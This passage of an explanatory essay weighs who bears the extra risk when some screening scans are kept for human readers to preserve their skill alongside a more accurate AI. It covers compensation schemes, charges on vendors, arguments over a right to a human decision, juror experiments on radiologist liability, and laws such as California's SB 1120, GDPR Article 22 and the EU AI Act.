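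Vinekar and colleagues describe a remedy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, which merged its residents' clinic with the senior doctors' practice and hid patients' insurance status and demographics from booking staff. *Integration of Trainee and Faculty Clinics at an Academic Medical Center* describes a neurology department that merged its clinics partly to address the perception that care was separate and unequal.

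Retained scans should be easier to share out fairly, since software can draw them at random without anyone knowing whose they are. But the draw has to cover the whole service. If the service retains scans only at the one hospital whose readers have time to spare, that hospital's patients carry all the extra risk. If some patients can pay for a guarantee that the AI will decide their scans, the extra risk falls on the other patients.

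### Paying for the harm or for harmless practice

The organisation could compensate patients harmed by the extra errors instead of justifying the risk to them. It chooses to have people keep deciding cases, and it benefits by being able to stay open when the AI fails. It can also spread the cost of compensation across its whole budget, whereas a patient with a missed cancer bears the harm alone. If people who impose a risk for their own purposes should cover the harm it does, even when nobody was careless, the organisation owes compensation.

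It is hard to work out whom to compensate. The policy adds only 100 errors a year overall, but about 332 patients could each show that the AI would have read their scan correctly. Compensating all of them at $10,000 each would cost about $3.3 million, more than three times the net harm of $1 million. The 232 or so patients whose scans the reader got right and the AI would have got wrong will not pay anything to offset this. Many of the reader's errors will also come to light only years later, or never.

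The service could avoid this by paying before anyone knows the result. A 2-percentage-point increase in the chance of an error that does $10,000 of harm is an expected loss of $200. Paying $200 to every patient with a retained scan would cost $1 million a year, and nobody would have to establish who was harmed. But a patient whose cancer was missed would still receive only $200. If the service offered the $200 in return for consent, poorer patients would probably accept more often and so would again bear more of the extra errors.

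The organisation could also spend the money on practice that affects nobody. Medicine already does some of this. *Teaching Without Harm* lists virtual reality programs, animal models and donated bodies among the ways that trainees learn procedures. It also discusses letting trainees work on patients who have just died, which raises its own consent problem. The screening service does not currently have to pay for the harm. If it did, it would buy practice readings instead, unless live decisions preserved much more skill.

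The main weakness of this position is that the organisation can avoid paying by letting its readers' skills decay. It would then cause no extra errors in normal times, but its patients would face more errors in an outage, which may never happen or may happen under another manager. A rule that made organisations pay for extra errors would also have to set a minimum level of unaided skill, which a regulator could check by testing readers on old cases.

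### Charging those who profit

Others argue that the companies that sell the AI and the organisations that save on staff should pay to keep people in practice. People have to make a special effort to practise only because the AI has taken over the work that used to keep their skills up, and these companies and organisations chose that change and gain from it. On this view, those who profit from creating a risk should pay to guard against it.

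The invented service could afford these costs. Paying people to read all 100,000 scans at five minutes each would cost $1.25 million a year, so having the AI decide 95% of them would save about $1.19 million before the price of the AI. Practice readings would use about 5% of that saving, and compensating patients for retained cases, at $1 million a year, would use most of it.

It is less clear who profits. If readers would have misread 7% of the 95,000 scans and the AI misreads 5%, patients avoid 1,900 errors a year, worth $19 million at $10,000 per error. That is about 16 times what the service saves on staff. A charge on the vendor would probably raise the price of the AI, and if the higher price delayed its adoption elsewhere, patients there would keep getting less accurate readings.

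Supporters can reply that a charge could be too small to delay anything and could depend on the risk each vendor creates. A vendor whose system is down for 30 days would pay far more than one whose system is down for a few hours. Vendors could then lower their charges by making their systems more reliable, which would also reduce the need for retained cases.

If a charge on vendors funds the cases kept for people to decide, the same 5,000 patients still face a higher chance of error. The charge helps those patients only if the money compensates them or pays for practice that affects nobody's care.

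### Whether people are owed a human decision

These positions treat a retained case purely as a burden on the patient. Some people think organisations owe a human decision to the people they decide about. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that replacing flawed human judgement need not be an improvement, because deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. The point is strongest where somebody has to judge what a person deserves, as in sentencing, and weaker where a radiologist decides whether a scan shows a cancer.

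The law professor Aziz Huq has made the most thorough case on the other side. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examined four grounds for a right to have a human make government decisions about a person: the overall accuracy of decisions, the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the demand for reasoned and individual treatment, and the wider effects on society. He concluded that none supports a general right.

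Huq argues that adding a person to check a good machine can increase the total number of errors. He discusses participation through the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because of a mistake in an automated background check. The mistake came to light only when a person looked into the result. Huq points out that if everyone could appeal to a person, as her story seems to recommend, people with bad claims would appeal too, and the reviewer would not always be able to tell the bad claims from the good ones. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, he imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved and winning some of the appeals, which makes the grades less accurate overall.

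Huq also doubts that dignity always favours a human decision. A welfare applicant may find it more humiliating to have a hurried official judge their failings than to have a machine process their form. Cary Coglianese, another law professor, agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), and adds that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions.

Huq accepts that human decisions can have benefits beyond the case at hand, but argues that this makes them a tool for designing institutions rather than a right that an individual can claim. Keeping a reader in practice is one such benefit, so a service that retains a scan for practice can't justify this as respecting the patient's right to a human decision.

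Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. The system must not rely on flawed data, and must meet the usual standards of performance and respect due process, privacy and equality. He limits the right to matters that a machine can predict from plenty of past data, and excludes decisions with a moral element. If the right extended to hospitals, a patient could complain that a scan was kept for a person to read. The complaint might fail, because a right to a machine that meets a standard does not guarantee the most accurate decision available.

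In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose a right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. If people handled the challenges, they would get practice on cases where the affected person had asked for a review. But most challenges would probably come from people who had received unfavourable decisions, so the reviewers would seldom see cases that the AI had wrongly decided in someone's favour.

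Communities sometimes choose human decisions even when they are worse. Huq recounts that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, gave up a machine-learning tool that was good at finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices that found far fewer. The extra errors fell on the households whose bad pipes stayed in the ground, whether or not they had pushed for the change. Political support can also turn a preference for human decisions into law. Shany (2023) considers the right to a human decision as a possible new human right and notes that, in practice, such rights have rested on broad political support as well as moral claims and an analysis of the problem.

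### Who pays when a radiologist overrides a correct AI

At present, patients probably bear most of the harm from the extra errors. To win a negligence claim, a patient generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably competent practitioner and that this caused the harm. Competent radiologists miss some disease, so many wrong readings are not negligent. A radiologist who is wrong on 7% of scans is not negligent merely because the AI would have been wrong on 5%. A patient harmed by an error that isn't negligent usually gets no compensation.

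Jurors may be more likely to hold a doctor liable when they learn that the AI had the right answer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient. Just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI, half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

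When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clears were wrong cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

A second experiment by the same researchers tested whether the radiologist's order of work changed people's judgments. The 282 participants in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* read about a radiologist who dismissed an AI's correct warning of a brain bleed, after which the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. If the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the warning, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. If the radiologist had read the scan without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

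Reading first also gives people unaided practice, so here the legal incentive supports the need for practice, but in other respects the two conflict. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have strong reasons not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement will count against them, and that patients then suffer the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests. A radiologist who accepts every AI finding out of fear of a lawsuit avoids wrongly overriding the AI, but also passes on its false alarms and gets little practice at judging.

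The experiments did not test the situation retained cases would create, where a service runs the AI on a scan, withholds its answer from the reader, and later has a record showing that the AI was right. Jurors might forgive the reader, who never saw the AI's answer, and blame the service for withholding it to give the reader practice. If so, the service would have a reason not to run the AI on retained scans, but then it could not measure the accuracy gap. Participants also judged hypothetical cases alone, whereas real jurors hear from expert witnesses and deliberate together. Most real malpractice cases settle out of court.

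### Laws that require a person to decide

Some laws require people to make the decisions, whatever the accuracy gap. California's *SB 1120* (2024) bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity when a health plan reviews a doctor's request for treatment. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide whether the care is medically necessary. The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), repeats the rule for insurers and requires them to review their tools' performance periodically.

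If an AI became more accurate than these reviewers, the law would make decisions less accurate than they could be for everyone whose request went to review. These patients would have some protection, because the plan must give the reasons for a denial in writing, describe the criteria it used and explain how to file a grievance. A patient whose cancer is missed lacks this protection, because they don't know there is an error to contest until the disease appears.

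Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based only on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, including for explicit consent, but people can usually still ask for human intervention when one applies. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of that human review. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI, or who agrees with it without checking, may therefore satisfy the request without helping the person who made it. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues more broadly that such policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they can't.

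Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them. It does not generally require a person to decide each case, so a service could comply while the AI decided most scans, provided that someone could step in. Article 14 does not apply yet, because an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Medical devices have generally belonged to the later group.

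None of these laws plainly requires an organisation to tell people that it left their case to a person so that staff could practise. SB 1120 requires health plans to describe their use of AI in written policies that patients can request, but the explanation a patient receives with a denial need not mention AI. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Article 14 of the AI Act does not require organisations to tell people anything, but Article 26 will require users of many listed high-risk systems to tell people that an AI is helping to make decisions about them.

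These disclosure rules are all based on the assumption that people need a warning about the machine. If they applied to the invented screening service, it might have to tell 95,000 patients that the AI alone decided their scans. It would not have to tell the other 5,000 that their scans went to a less accurate reader, unless the general law on informed consent required it. A court would have to decide whether the choice of reader is a risk that patients must be told about.
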